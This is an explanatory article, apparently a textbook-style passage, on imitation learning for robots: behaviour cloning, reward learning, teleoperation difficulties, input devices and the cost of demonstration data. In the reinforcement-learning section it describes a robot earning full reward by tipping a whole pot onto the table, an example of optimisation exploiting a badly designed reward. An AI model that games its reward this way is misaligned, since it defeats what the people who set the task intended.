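# The Cost and Unreliability of Demonstrations for Training Robots and Control Agents

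## How an agent learns from being shown and from being judged

Imitation learning is a family of methods for training an agent, meaning a robot or a program that controls a car, a simulated body or a game character, from examples of a task. The examples are usually demonstrations, which are recordings of a person performing the task. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) note in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook developed from a Stanford course, that showing a robot what to do can be easier or safer than programming it or letting it experiment. They also warn that demonstrations can take a lot of time and money, and that a robot that copies a poor or inconsistent teacher may perform poorly itself. These problems, and the fact that nobody can demonstrate some behaviours, are part of the reason researchers began asking people to judge an agent's attempts instead of demonstrating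 the task.

### A robot that pours coffee

A robot with two arms might be trained to pour coffee, holding the pot in one gripper and steadying the mug with the other. Many times a second, the robot receives an observation, which is the current camera images and the positions of its joints. It responds with an action, in the simplest case a target position for every joint. The policy is the learned rule that turns observations into actions. In current systems it is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters. Some policies also take a written instruction such as "fill the blue mug". *Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning* (2025), for example, treats images, joint state and an optional instruction as the policy's input.

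Before the robot moves, a lower layer of control converts the agent's action into position, velocity or torque commands for the individual joints (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation*).

A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions in all or part of one attempt. An attempt that the robot makes under its own policy is called a rollout. A demonstration on the robot also produces a trajectory, but a person chooses the actions.

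### What a demonstration contains

*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes ALOHA, a two-armed robot similar to the imaginary coffee pourer. The operator, the person who controls the robot during recording, moves a pair of smaller "leader" arms by hand, and the working arms copy them joint by joint. Four webcams film the scene, two of them from the robot's wrists. The system stores the images and the joint positions of both pairs of arms fifty times a second.

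The observation consists of the images and the working arms' positions. The action is recorded from the leader arms' positions because the working arms' positions alone would lose information about force. If the operator keeps pressing down after the mug reaches the table, the working arm stops while the leader arm travels a little further, and the gap between the two determines how hard the motors push.

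Each arm has six joints and a gripper, so one action for both arms is fourteen numbers. Zhao and colleagues trained the robot on about 50 demonstrations of a task, ten minutes in all. Each demonstration therefore averaged roughly twelve seconds, or 600 time steps and 8,400 action numbers. The robot learned tasks such as slotting in a battery and opening a condiment cup, with 80–90% success. Other recordings hold much less data. The robot in *Explainable Hierarchical Imitation Learning for Robotic Drink Pouring* (2021) learned from one camera's images and the gripper's velocities, over 80 trials in 20 scenes with different containers or drinks.

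There are four main ways to make such a recording:

- In guiding by hand, or kinesthetic teaching, a person takes hold of the robot's arm and moves it through the pour while the robot stores its own joint positions.
- In teleoperation, a person controls the robot through a device such as a headset, hand controllers or a second arm.
- With a handheld gripper, a person carries a camera-equipped gripper to the pot and does the task with it, and software later converts the gripper's path into motions for a robot.
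- With video of a person, a camera films someone pouring with bare hands, and software has to reconstruct the actions from the pictures.

*Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu et al., 2026), a survey of robot training data, describes a tradeoff between how easily recordings can be made in large numbers and how directly a robot can use them. Recordings made on the robot itself are the most directly usable, because the same robot can execute the stored actions unchanged. They are also the hardest to collect, since every hour requires a robot, an operator and someone to reset the scene. A handheld gripper can be taken into any kitchen, but it records nothing about the robot's joints. Video is even easier to collect, but it contains no robot actions.

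Teleoperation matters most for what follows. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, calls it historically one of the most common ways to make these recordings, and gives the example of someone using a pair of robot arms to pour water from a pitcher into a glass. Hand controllers require one more conversion than a leader arm does. In the wine-pouring set-up in *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (2026), software reads the positions of two virtual-reality controllers and computes the joint commands that put the robot's hands in corresponding places.

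### Copying the actions

The most direct use of demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy by supervised learning to reproduce the demonstrated actions. Supervised learning fits a model to pairs of inputs and correct outputs. Here the input is an observation from the recording, and the correct output is the operator's next action.

Pool the time steps of all the demonstrations and number them from 1 to $N$. At step $k$ the recording holds an observation $o_k$ and an action $a_k$. The policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, produces its own action $\pi_\theta(o_k)$. For continuous actions such as joint positions, a common loss (the quantity that training makes as small as possible) is the mean squared error:

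$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \lVert \pi_\theta(o_k) - a_k \rVert^2$$

If the operator turned the wrist to 0.50 radians and the policy outputs 0.53, that joint adds 0.0009 to the sum. Training repeatedly adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the sum until it stops falling.

Many policies output a probability for each possible action instead of a single one. The survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) gives the loss for that case, the average negative log-likelihood:

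$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid o_k)$$

The negative log-likelihood loss is small when the policy assigns high probability to what the operator did. It works better than squared error when an operator reaches around a sugar bowl on the left one day and on the right the next. A policy that minimises squared error tends towards the average of the two paths, which goes through the bowl.

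Both formulas measure the distance between two actions at one time step, not whether the robot completes the task. A policy can stay very close to the operator's actions on average and still miss the mug by a centimetre at the moment when that matters. The formulas also don't account for what happens after a small error has carried the arms somewhere no operator ever took them, a problem known as distribution shift. Behaviour cloning has these limits, but it is simple. *LeRobot* (2026), which describes a software library for robot learning, attributes behaviour cloning's appeal to two things: nobody has to design a measure of success, and the robot has less need for risky experiments. Reducing that risk is important when the robot is handling hot coffee.

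### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning starts from the measure of success. A reward is a number that the agent receives for what it does, high for good results and low for bad ones. The agent makes an attempt, collects rewards, and a learning algorithm changes the policy so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. Then it tries again. Formally the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over an attempt,

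$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T \,\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ stands for the average over the attempts that the policy $\pi$ produces, $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$, $T$ is the last time step, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 and often just below 1, makes later rewards count for slightly less.

This formula doesn't use demonstrations, so the robot could in principle learn to pour better than any operator. But Gammelli and colleagues point out that many of these algorithms need so many attempts that training on a physical robot can be prohibitively expensive. Rewards also often arrive late or rarely. If the only reward comes when the mug is full, a robot that moves at random will almost never receive one, and the algorithm will have little to learn from.

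Someone then has to specify the reward. Suppose an engineer rewards the robot for coffee leaving the pot. The robot can earn the full reward by tipping the whole pot onto the table. If the engineer adds a penalty for a wet table, the safest policy may be never to lift the pot. Each change is reasonable, but a person means many things by "pour me a coffee". Gammelli and colleagues cite the difficulty of designing rewards, and the way optimisation can exploit a badly designed one, as reasons to use demonstrations.

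### Inferring the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations to infer a reward that would explain the operator's actions, then trains a policy to earn it. The textbook's example is a car that has to cross a city quickly. A behaviour-cloning policy learns to turn right at a particular junction and has no guidance at a junction the human driver never visited. A reward inferred from the same routes might favour roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, which is useful on any street. An inferred reward can also suit a robot whose body differs from the demonstrator's, because the best way to reach a goal depends on the body.

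In the standard formulation, engineers choose some measurable features of the task and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of them. For coffee these could be how full the mug is and how dry the table stays. Write $w$ for the unknown weights and $\mu(\pi)$ for the feature totals that a policy $\pi$ collects on average, with later time steps discounted as before. If the operator's way of pouring, $\pi^*$, really is the best one, then for every other policy

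$$w \cdot \mu(\pi^*) \ge w \cdot \mu(\pi)$$

Too many sets of reward weights make the recorded pours score at least as high as any alternative. Even setting every weight to zero works, because all pours then score the same. More than one sensible set of weights can also fit. If every recorded pour stops two centimetres below the rim, it is impossible to tell from the recordings whether the operator was leaving room for milk or was afraid of spilling.

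One well-known way around the problem, apprenticeship learning, gives up on finding the true weights. It looks for a policy whose feature totals lie within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the operator's. As long as the weight vector has length at most 1,

$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu(\pi^*)| \le \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert \mu(\pi) - \mu(\pi^*) \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

so the robot scores nearly as well as the operator by the operator's own standard, whatever that standard was. This is a neat result, and it leans on its assumptions. The features have to include what the operator cared about. The operator also has to be good: when the demonstrations are poor there may be no weights under which they beat the alternatives, and the calculation can fall back on the useless all-zero answer. The method isn't cheap either, since it trains a new policy each time it revises its guess about the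 reward.

### Judging instead of showing

All of this still requires someone to produce demonstrations. The alternative is to let the agent act and have a person judge which attempt was better. The coffee robot makes two rollouts, and a judge watches a short clip of each and picks one. This choice is called a comparison. A learning algorithm infers a reward from many comparisons, and the agent then trains to increase it. The judge doesn't have to control the robot or write a formula, but provides far less information than a demonstrator. A twelve-second demonstration on ALOHA contains 8,400 action numbers, while a comparison contains one binary choice and doesn't specify how any joint should move, so the robot has to find the right movements by trial.

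### Doing, controlling and recognising

Whether that exchange is a good one depends on what people can do. A person may be able to pour coffee by hand without being able to control a robot to pour it, and recognising a successful attempt when they see one is a third, separate ability.

A task that takes a person seconds by hand can take much longer through a robot. In *Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction* (Ali Pour, Martin and colleagues, 2026), two operators controlled a humanoid robot, using a headset and hand tracking for its upper body and foot pedals for its legs. Picking up a hand tool, carrying it about four metres and putting it in a bin took 4 seconds by hand and 72 seconds through the robot. Covering a sheet of paper with a paint roller took 47 seconds by hand and 149 through the robot, and a fifth of the robot attempts failed, mainly because the robot gripped the roller badly.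 The study is small, with ten trials per person and task, and it cannot separate the operators' difficulties from the robot's own slowness. Still, the operator without virtual-reality experience painted faster than the other by hand (40 seconds against 53) but more slowly through the robot (169 against 129), which hints that skill at a task may not carry over to controlling a robot that does it.

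People can find it hard to make a robot do a task they can do themselves. In the wine-pouring example from *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, the person about to record demonstrations can presumably pour a glass of wine unaided, but first requests new control software, with constraints and a filter to make the teleoperation easier. Even when an operator gets the robot to succeed, the recording may be poor, full of pauses and detours, as *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) describes.

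Judging a coffee pour looks much easier than demonstrating one. *Explainable Hierarchical Imitation Learning for Robotic Drink Pouring* lists three failures: a spilled drink, an overflowing container and one that is not full enough. Someone who has never seen a robot, or whose hands shake too much to lift the pot, could spot any of these. They would need a good view, because a camera in front of the mug will miss coffee running down the back. They may also see that one pour was worse than another without knowing which of its 600 time steps made it worse.

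## Why controlling a robot well enough to teach it is hard

Much of the difficulty of recording a good demonstration comes from the operator's delayed and limited feedback from the task. Someone pouring coffee by hand feels the pot grow lighter and sees the stream as soon as it starts. An operator pouring through a robot sees the stream slightly late, often on a screen, and with most devices can't feel the pot.

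### The loop between hand and robot

Suppose the operator wants the spout two centimetres further left and moves a hand controller. Software filters out hand tremor and converts the controller's position into joint angles, a calculation called inverse kinematics. The motors take time to reach those angles. A camera then films the result and sends the picture over a video link to the operator, who only now sees that the spout has moved three centimetres instead of two. The correction has to go through the same steps.

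The Maniformer team, in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, splits the total delay in this loop, $D$, into four parts:

$$D = d_{\text{send}} + d_{\text{process}} + \max_{j \in B} d_j + d_{\text{picture}}$$

Here $d_{\text{send}}$ is the time a command takes to travel to the robot, and $d_{\text{process}}$ is the delay that filtering and conversion add. $B$ is the set of body parts the task needs, such as the arm, gripper and waist, and $d_j$ is the time part $j$ takes to respond. $d_{\text{picture}}$ is the time the picture takes to come back. The formula uses the largest $d_j$ on the assumption that all the parts move at once, so the operator waits for the slowest. If the arm responds in 80 milliseconds and the gripper in 150, a faster arm would not shorten the loop.

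It is easy to underestimate $d_{\text{process}}$. The team found filters that took less than a hundredth of a millisecond to compute but made the motion lag by more than 200 milliseconds at some movement frequencies. A smoothing filter blends the current hand position with earlier ones, so its output is available at once but corresponds roughly to where the hand was a moment ago.

In a test of the effect of delay, operators steered a simulated gripper to random positions and orientations with extra delay added to the system's own 33 milliseconds. Reaching a 2 cm target took about 13 seconds with no added delay, 26 seconds with 200 milliseconds and 62 seconds with 800. In both delayed cases, the extra time was about sixty times the added delay. Operators overshoot, wait to see where the gripper has ended up, then reverse, and each of these steps adds the delay again. Once the total delay fell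 below about 100 milliseconds, operators hardly noticed it and further reductions helped little. Each condition had only ten trials, so the trend is more reliable than the exact times.

A low command rate also slows operators down. Zhao and colleagues had six people who had never used ALOHA control it at fifty commands a second and at five. Threading a zip tie took them 20 seconds at the faster rate and 33 at the slower one. Separating two stacked plastic cups took 10 seconds at the faster rate and 16 at the slower one.

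### A body that is awkward to drive

Some corrections are needed because of the arm's limited range of motion, not delay. An arm may be able to reach the mug but unable to hold the pot at the angle needed to pour. The Maniformer team tested this with computer models of 25 two-armed robots, using 10,075 positions around the body and up to 64 tool directions at each. In a vertical slice through the shoulder, a humanoid's arm could at best reach 55% of the positions in at least one direction, but averaged over the slice, it could point the tool in only 41% of the directions. For a pair of arms bolted to a table, the figures were 91% and 75%.

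A movable waist that let the shoulder shift by up to 15 cm increased the reachable area to between 3.4 and 5.5 times its former size. Making the tool 10 cm longer increased the number of reachable positions by 39%, but it also pushed the joints closer to the ends of their range, where small adjustments become difficult. The models leave out collisions and the dynamics of real motors, so a real robot would probably do somewhat worse.

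But a waist gives the operator one more thing to control. In the simplest set-up, the hand controllers drive everything, and the operator switches modes to roll the base, bend the waist or reach with the arm. The team compared this with two alternatives, running each set-up 30 times per task. Picking an item off the floor and placing it on a table behind the robot took a median of 35.7 seconds with mode switching. It took 26.7 seconds when software computed the waist's position from where the hands were going, and 16.7 seconds when the operator's headset also steered the base and head. Wiping two separate spots on a table took 27.0, 19.3 and 15.3 seconds, respectively.

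Operators also have to learn to use this freedom. In the team's logs, novices tended to move one body part at a time, while experienced operators overlapped the movements. Six operators went from about 180–400 successful items an hour to 790–1,030 over five to seven weeks. These figures come from work records without a comparison group, so other improvements at the workplace may have contributed. People can learn a single task much faster. *Mobile ALOHA* (2024), which describes a version of ALOHA on wheels, reports that eight graduate students cut their time for wiping up spilled wine from 46 to 28 seconds in five attempts, and came close to an expert's speed.

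Contact causes trouble of its own. Under position control, the motors push towards the commanded position however hard that turns out to be. A door handle travels on an arc, and if the operator's hand strays from the arc, the robot strains against the hinge. Force control lets the arm give way a little. An experienced operator tried both modes on each of four tasks, 30 times per mode:

| Task | Success, force control | Success, position control | Peak force, force control | Peak force, position control |
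|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 100% | 100% | 12.1 N | 11.2 N |
| Opening a door | 100% | 83.3% | 34.6 N | 120.5 N |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 100% | 80.0% | 29.2 N | 94.4 N |
| Carrying a box (left / right hand) | 100% | 86.7% | 32.7 / 25.7 N | 72.6 / 85.3 N |

The gaps in success amount to four to six failures out of 30, which is suggestive but not overwhelming. The forces differ far more, although the team took them from representative recordings rather than averages over all the trials. By the team's count, 18.5% of its 207,030 hours of recordings are of tasks that clearly need this kind of give.

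Operators also tire. The virtual-reality headset makes the robot quickest to drive, but it also becomes uncomfortable soonest. In nine sessions per device, operators worked for an average of 19 minutes with the headset before reporting discomfort, compared with 62 minutes with an ordinary screen and 63 with a 3D screen. The team excluded two unusually short sessions each for the headset and the 3D screen. Including them lowers the averages to about 16 minutes for the headset and 54 for the 3D screen.

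All of these control experiments involve few operators, tasks and devices, as the team acknowledges. Results might differ with other robots or less skilled people. In the same study, the team trained policies on flawed recordings and found that the robots reproduced much of the operators' wasted motion.

### Choosing an input device

Guiding the robot by hand removes most of the loop. The motors cancel out the arm's weight, and the operator watches the scene directly and feels every contact. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared hand guidance with a joystick and with hand gestures tracked by a sensor. Eight participants needed about 24 seconds to wrap a cable around a fixture by hand guidance, and more than a minute with either of the other methods. When the robot replayed the recordings, the cable wraps succeeded 58% of the time for hand guidance, 53%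 for the joystick and 49% for gestures, so on this task hand guidance saved a lot of time but made the replays only slightly more reliable. For simply picking up a peg from above, the joystick was the most reliable method, at 99% against 88% for hand guidance.

Replaying a recording is an easier test than learning from it. In *How to Train Your Robots?*, Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025) trained policies on data from hand guidance, a VR controller and a SpaceMouse, a knob that the operator pushes, tilts and twists to set the gripper's velocity. One person recorded 100 demonstrations of each task with each device. The hand-guided data produced the best policies for opening a drawer and for turning a glass upside down, but the policy trained on it did badly at pressing the pump of a sanitiser bottle.

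Hand guidance records the positions the arm passes through but no motor commands, because a person is moving the arm. Li and colleagues therefore had the robot repeat each motion on its own, which supplied the commands and gave camera images without a person's hands in them. This replay failed at first on the pump, because the arm's position barely changes however hard someone presses. They added a correction that got the pump to work but made the motion jerky.

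Li and colleagues also asked twelve students to try all three devices. The students needed less practice with hand guidance and found it less frustrating but physically harder, and most said they would choose teleoperation to collect a large dataset. One compromise is to mix hand-guided and VR recordings. This produced better policies than either kind alone, although for the glass the mix beat pure hand guidance by only one trial in 20.

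A leader arm preserves some of the feel of hand guiding and keeps the operator out of the camera's view. In *GELLO*, Wu, Shentu and colleagues (2023) built leader arms that were half-size replicas of industrial arms. Twelve people with no professional training in teleoperation controlled two robot arms through five tasks with these and two other kinds of device. They succeeded in 92% of attempts with the replicas, 72% with VR controllers and 63% with a pair of SpaceMouse-type devices. The robots hit themselves or each other five times with the VR controllers and once with the replicas. Someone using a VR controller watches the gripper and forgets the robot's elbow. A replica has an elbow too, and it resists when the real joint would be near its limit. Ye and colleagues add that leader arms preserve the timing between two hands, which matters for jobs like folding a towel. But the replicas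 did not transmit the force of contact. Participants also had only five minutes to practise with each device, and more practice might have narrowed the gap.

The evidence comparing VR controllers with the SpaceMouse is mixed. In *Static Is Not Enough*, Zhou, Hou and Baraka (2026) had 25 people use both. On two static tasks, which allow slow and separate movements, the success rates were 94% and 78% with VR and 84% and 77% with the SpaceMouse, and neither difference was statistically significant. The other two tasks required one continuous motion. Participants flipped an object in a pan in 31% of attempts with VR and never with the SpaceMouse. They pulled a sheet of paper from under a standing bottle in 51% of attempts with VR and 33% with the SpaceMouse. The VR controller turns a flick of the wrist into a sharp command, whereas the SpaceMouse sets a smoothed velocity, so the same flick produces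 a steady rotation.

Everyone in that study used VR first, so practice on the tasks should have helped the SpaceMouse and fatigue should have hurt it. The bias could go either way, though it is difficult to see how it would produce a zero. Other studies report better results for the SpaceMouse. In *A User Study on the Suitability of Teleoperation Interfaces* (2026), 23 people pushed buttons better with a VR controller but turned knobs better with a 3D mouse, which they also found less demanding for turning knobs. Li and colleagues saw no significant difference between the two devices, and their participants disliked repeatedly resetting the VR controller's reference position during large rotations. Zhou and colleagues' participants also complained about rotation, but with the SpaceMouse. "VR" covers a lot of different software, and how that software converts hand rotation into robot motion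 may matter as much as the device.

### Motions that nobody can show

Each of these devices translates human movements into robot movements, but the two bodies differ, so sometimes there is no good translation. Someone has to decide which robot movement counts as equivalent to a given human one. Robotics researchers call this the correspondence problem. It is mild for a two-jaw gripper, which a person can control with finger and thumb, and much worse for a robot hand with many joints.

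*TypeTele* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used robot hands with sixteen joints each. The usual software moves the robot's fingers so that the directions from wrist to fingertips match the operator's as closely as possible. With it, participants picked up a tennis ball 95% of the time but never succeeded at five of the nine tasks: using scissors, spraying water, pouring from a heavy kettle, opening a large box, and holding two objects in one hand. People can easily do most of these tasks with their own hands. The robot hand has different proportions, so copying a human grip faithfully may make it touch the object in the wrong places or make its fingers collide. Opening the large box requires a wider spread than a human hand has.

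Their system gives up on copying the hand's shape. It has a library of 30 hand postures, each with an open version and a closed version, and an AI model suggests one for the task. The operator then controls only how far the hand closes. If $p$ runs from 0 for an open human hand to 1 for a closed one, the robot's joint angles are

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{open}} + p\,(\theta_{\text{closed}} - \theta_{\text{open}})$$

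With this change, participants succeeded at the five previously impossible tasks in 70–95% of attempts. Ten people each did two of the nine tasks, so each figure comes from about two people, but a rise from zero to at least 70% is still hard to explain by luck.

Fast tasks are also hard to demonstrate. In *ALOHA Lightning*, Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026) wanted a robot to toss a ball with one arm and catch it with the other. The task lasts less than two seconds, which leaves hardly any time to see an error and correct it. The team could not do it with leader arms, but succeeded by guiding the robot's own arms by hand. In a separate test with seven people who had little or no teleoperation experience, hand guidance was up to three times faster than leader arms for inserting a battery. The abstract reports success rates above 80% for a list of tasks that includes the toss, but in the detailed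 results the trained robot threw the ball every time and caught it only half the time.

Speeding up a policy trained on slow recordings made it less reliable in tests by Yao and colleagues. A policy trained on leader-arm recordings inserted the battery in 55% of attempts at its normal speed. Doubling the rate of commands cut the success rate to 15%, and skipping every other action cut it to 30%. A policy trained on fast, hand-guided recordings succeeded in 85% of attempts. The operator's hands appeared in the images from those recordings but would be missing when the robot worked alone, so the team blacked out the same regions of the image in training and in use.

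Other motions are slow enough, but the human body can't make them. A robot's wrist can turn through several full revolutions, while a person's stops well short of one. A robot may also have joints with no human counterpart, so it is unclear what the operator should move to control them.

### Letting the robot supply the motion

Van Haastregt, Orthmann and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Imitation Learning*, let the operator leave such parts of a demonstration to the robot. Their Teleoperation Augmentation Primitives are small pre-programmed helpers that the operator triggers in the middle of a demonstration with a button, a menu or a spoken command. They come in four types:

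- An axis lock holds chosen directions fixed. Once a needle points straight at a vial, the operator can lock the rotation and only has to push.
- A perching waypoint sends the gripper to a preset pose, for example one from which the camera on the wrist can see the next target.
- An anchor stores the current pose for later use. The operator can mark where a drawer is, and a later primitive can carry a mug to it.
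- A routine runs a fixed sequence. To unscrew a cap, the gripper closes, turns, opens, turns back and closes again, repeats this as often as necessary, and lifts.

The recording includes the trigger, so the policy can learn to use it. At each time step the action becomes $a_t = [x_t, p_t]$, where $x_t$ is the ordinary command of seven numbers and $p_t$ has one entry per primitive. Each entry is $+1$ around the moment its primitive runs and $-1$ otherwise. Behaviour cloning trains the policy to predict both parts. When the trained policy's entry for unscrewing rises above zero, the unscrewing routine controls the robot until it finishes, and then the policy resumes control.

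In a controlled test, Van Haastregt and colleagues inserted primitives at suitable points in existing human demonstrations of two simulated tasks, then ran 1,500 attempts with each kind of policy. Success at fitting a nut over a peg rose from 37% to 53%, and success at putting a mug away in a drawer rose from 20% to 32%. Policies trained on the same modified recordings without the trigger entries reached 30% and 24%. On the nut task, this was worse than training on the original recordings, even though the modified ones were tidier. The nut policy trained without trigger entries saw only the wrist camera's picture and had to imitate a precise move towards a peg that was out of view.

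On a real robot, a policy with the unscrewing routine removed the cap in 14 of 21 attempts. A policy trained on the same recordings without the trigger removed it in 8. It tended to turn the cap once or twice and then pull, because a closed cap and a partly unscrewed one look almost the same on camera. On two other tasks, drawing liquid from a vial and moving it between open containers, the two policies' success counts differed by only one or two. The team also used routines to assemble industrial clutches, where the routines fetched the discs and the operator demonstrated only the insertions. In the best runs, the trained policy fit 70 discs without interruption.

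The demonstration of unscrewing now teaches the robot only when and where to unscrew, and a programmer has written the routine that does it. Each such task needs a new routine, and the routines in these tests did not check whether the gripper held anything. A routine was wrongly triggered in 20% of attempts at one simulated task and 7% at the other. Van Haastregt and colleagues did not measure whether the routines made the operators' work easier.

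When a task needs a programmer anyway, it is sometimes simpler to program the reward, as in the classic case of walking in simulation. The simulator already has the exact speed and height of the robot's body, so a few lines of code can reward forward movement and penalise falling, without anyone demonstrating or judging the steps. The agent can fall thousands of times, using only computing time. It is much harder to write a reward formula for a backflip, and no operator can steer even a simulated robot through one, but most people can judge how well a backflip was done.

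## What a large collection of demonstrations costs

An hour of usable demonstrations costs much more than an hour of an operator's wages. Much of the operator's shift goes into work that never reaches the training data, such as putting objects back, waiting for repairs and repeating failed attempts. The cost of one usable hour, $C$, is

$$C = \frac{w + e + s}{r \times a}$$

where $w$, $e$ and $s$ are the costs of wages, equipment and supervision for one hour of a shift, $r$ is the share of the shift that the operator spends recording, and $a$ is the share of the recordings that inspectors accept.

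### A worked example

The newsletter Inside China's Machine, in *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* (2026), gathered figures on China's data-collection industry that make reasonable inputs. Operators earn 21–26 yuan an hour, so take $w$ as 24. A humanoid robot from the manufacturer Leju sells for 308,100 yuan on average. If it lasts three years, it loses about 281 yuan of value a day, or 35 yuan for each hour of an eight-hour shift. The remaining inputs are assumptions: one supervisor on 44 yuan an hour looks after four operators, operators record for 10% of the shift, and inspectors accept 80% of the recordings. Then

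$$C = \frac{24 + 35 + 11}{0.10 \times 0.80} = 875 \text{ yuan}$$

or roughly $125. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change | Cost of a usable hour (yuan) |
|---|---|
| None | 875 |
| Halve supervision | 806 |
| Halve wages | 725 |
| Accept every recording | 700 |
| Halve the cost of equipment | 656 |
| Double the share of the shift spent recording | 438 |

Doubling the recording share halves the cost of a usable hour, which saves as much as halving wages, equipment and supervision costs together. If operators earned ten times as much, wages would make up 84% of the hourly cost and a usable hour would cost 3,575 yuan, but doubling the recording share would still halve that cost.

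A recording share of 10% is not pessimistic. In June 2025 a reporter visited a facility run by the robot maker AgiBot and watched a station set up as a drinks shop, which made about 200 recordings a day. Staff moved the items after every take and changed the style of cup and bag after every ten. Recordings in AgiBot's public dataset average 10.7 seconds. Over an eight-hour shift, 200 recordings means one every 2 minutes 24 seconds, so the robot was recording for about 7% of the time. (A judge who compares finished attempts saves the operator's work, but someone still has to reset the scene between them.)

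The drinks station was in use, and the facility as a whole recorded much less per robot. It collected about a million recordings in nine months, which Inside China's Machine converts to 6.6 minutes per robot per day, compared with 36 minutes at the drinks station. Robots break down, stations stand idle between tasks, and a robot loses value whether or not anyone uses it. Using 6.6 minutes in the worked example raises the cost from 875 to about 5,100 yuan.

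The newsletter's own estimates, which exclude supervision, premises and inspection, are 740–890 yuan at the drinks station's rate and 3,990–4,800 yuan at the facility's average rate. Buyers pay 500–1,000 yuan, so some producers may be selling at a loss. The higher estimate is uncertain because it relies on conflicting press reports and assumes that the number of robots stayed at a hundred and that AgiBot's public dataset is representative of everything the facility had recorded.

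### From hundreds of hours to hundreds of thousands

Until recently, a few hundred hours of demonstrations was a large collection. Google's RT-1 project, published in 2022, recorded about 130,000 trajectories using 13 robots over 17 months. According to *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026), DROID, a 2024 dataset, took 50 people 12 months and covered 564 scenes. Its 350 hours amount to seven hours of finished recordings per person, although collecting was probably not their full-time job. *HubEgo-100K* also describes the training data for π0, an influential vision-language-action model (a large pretrained policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions). π0's developers combined recordings from seven robot set-ups and 68 tasks with Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million trajectories from 22 kinds of robot.

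The largest open dataset in 2026 is ABC-130K, which Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*. It is far smaller than the collection of records used in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer team's study of teleoperation.

| Collection | Year | Hours | What went into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 2022 | about 390 (estimate) | 13 robots, 17 months |
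| DROID | 2024 | 350 | 50 people, 12 months |
| AgiBot World | 2025 | 2,976 | 1,001,552 trajectories |
| ABC-130K | 2026 | 3,553 | 134,806 trajectories, 195 tasks |
| Maniformer's records | 2026 | 207,030 | 20,253 task records |

The number of trajectories in a collection is a poor guide to its size. ABC-130K has about as many trajectories as RT-1, but they average 95 seconds each. The estimate of RT-1's size comes from Inside China's Machine, which assumed that RT-1's recordings were as short as AgiBot's, so the true size could be considerably higher.

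The Maniformer total is 58 times the size of ABC-130K, but the two may not be comparable, because ABC-130K counts only finished recordings and the Maniformer team reports "collection hours", which might include some of the time between recordings. At the drinks station's rate of 36 minutes a day, 207,030 hours of finished recordings would take about 945 robots working every day for a year. Even if the real figure is several times smaller, the gap between private and public collections is wide. *Physical AI* (2026), a review, cites a blog post in which the company Generalist AI claims more than 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation data.

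Some people in the industry think even this is far too little. The executive who runs AgiBot's collection operation estimates that robots need around 100 million hours to reach a general ability comparable to that of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. At 500 yuan an hour, that would cost 50 billion yuan, or about $7 billion. He has a commercial interest in data being scarce, and nobody has shown that any particular number of hours is enough.

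### The work

Inside China's Machine describes a training site in Shandong where 33 operators work with 31 robots. They work about seven and a half hours a day and have a daily quota of accepted recording time. If a take doesn't meet the standard, none of it counts and the operator has to redo it. Operators may repeat one sequence of movements more than a thousand times in a single scenario.

In China, a reporter for the newsletter Understanding AI watched men in virtual-reality headsets make humanoid robots do ordinary tasks such as opening fridges, sweeping up rubbish and moving pillows. The Standard reported in *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data* that China had at least 30 data-collection facilities by the end of 2025.

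Repetition also affects how many attempts are usable. Qiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reverse to Advance* that a split-second lapse in concentration can ruin an attempt. Operators get faster with practice, but if a ten-second task takes two minutes to reset, recording will still take up only a small part of a shift.

### Why more recordings in one place stop helping

Collecting demonstrations once might be affordable if a thousand of them in one kitchen taught a robot to pour coffee anywhere. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Fanqi Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether demonstrations generalize this way. They used handheld grippers to record two tasks: pouring water from a bottle into a mug, and placing a computer mouse on its pad. For each task, they collected 120 demonstrations with each of 32 objects in one place, then 120 in each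 of 32 places with one object, then 120 for each of 32 pairs of a new place and a new object.

The researchers trained behaviour-cloning policies on portions of this data that varied in the number of objects, places and demonstrations of each. Testers scored the robot in places or with objects not in the training data, awarding up to three points for each step of the task. The total was rescaled so that a perfect attempt scored 1. The testers ran policies in random order from the same starting positions, which made it harder to favour one by accident.

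Adding objects helped a lot, with policies scoring above 0.8 on unfamiliar objects after training on eight and above 0.9 after training on 32. Adding places also helped, though more slowly at first. Adding demonstrations in the same places helped only up to a point. In a larger set of more than 6,400 demonstrations from 16 places, performance stopped improving at about 800. It levelled off at 50 demonstrations per pair of place and object, which came to 400 for 8 pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32.

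The shortfall from a perfect score, $1 - S$, roughly followed a power law in the number of pairs, $X$:

$$1 - S = \beta X^{-\alpha}$$

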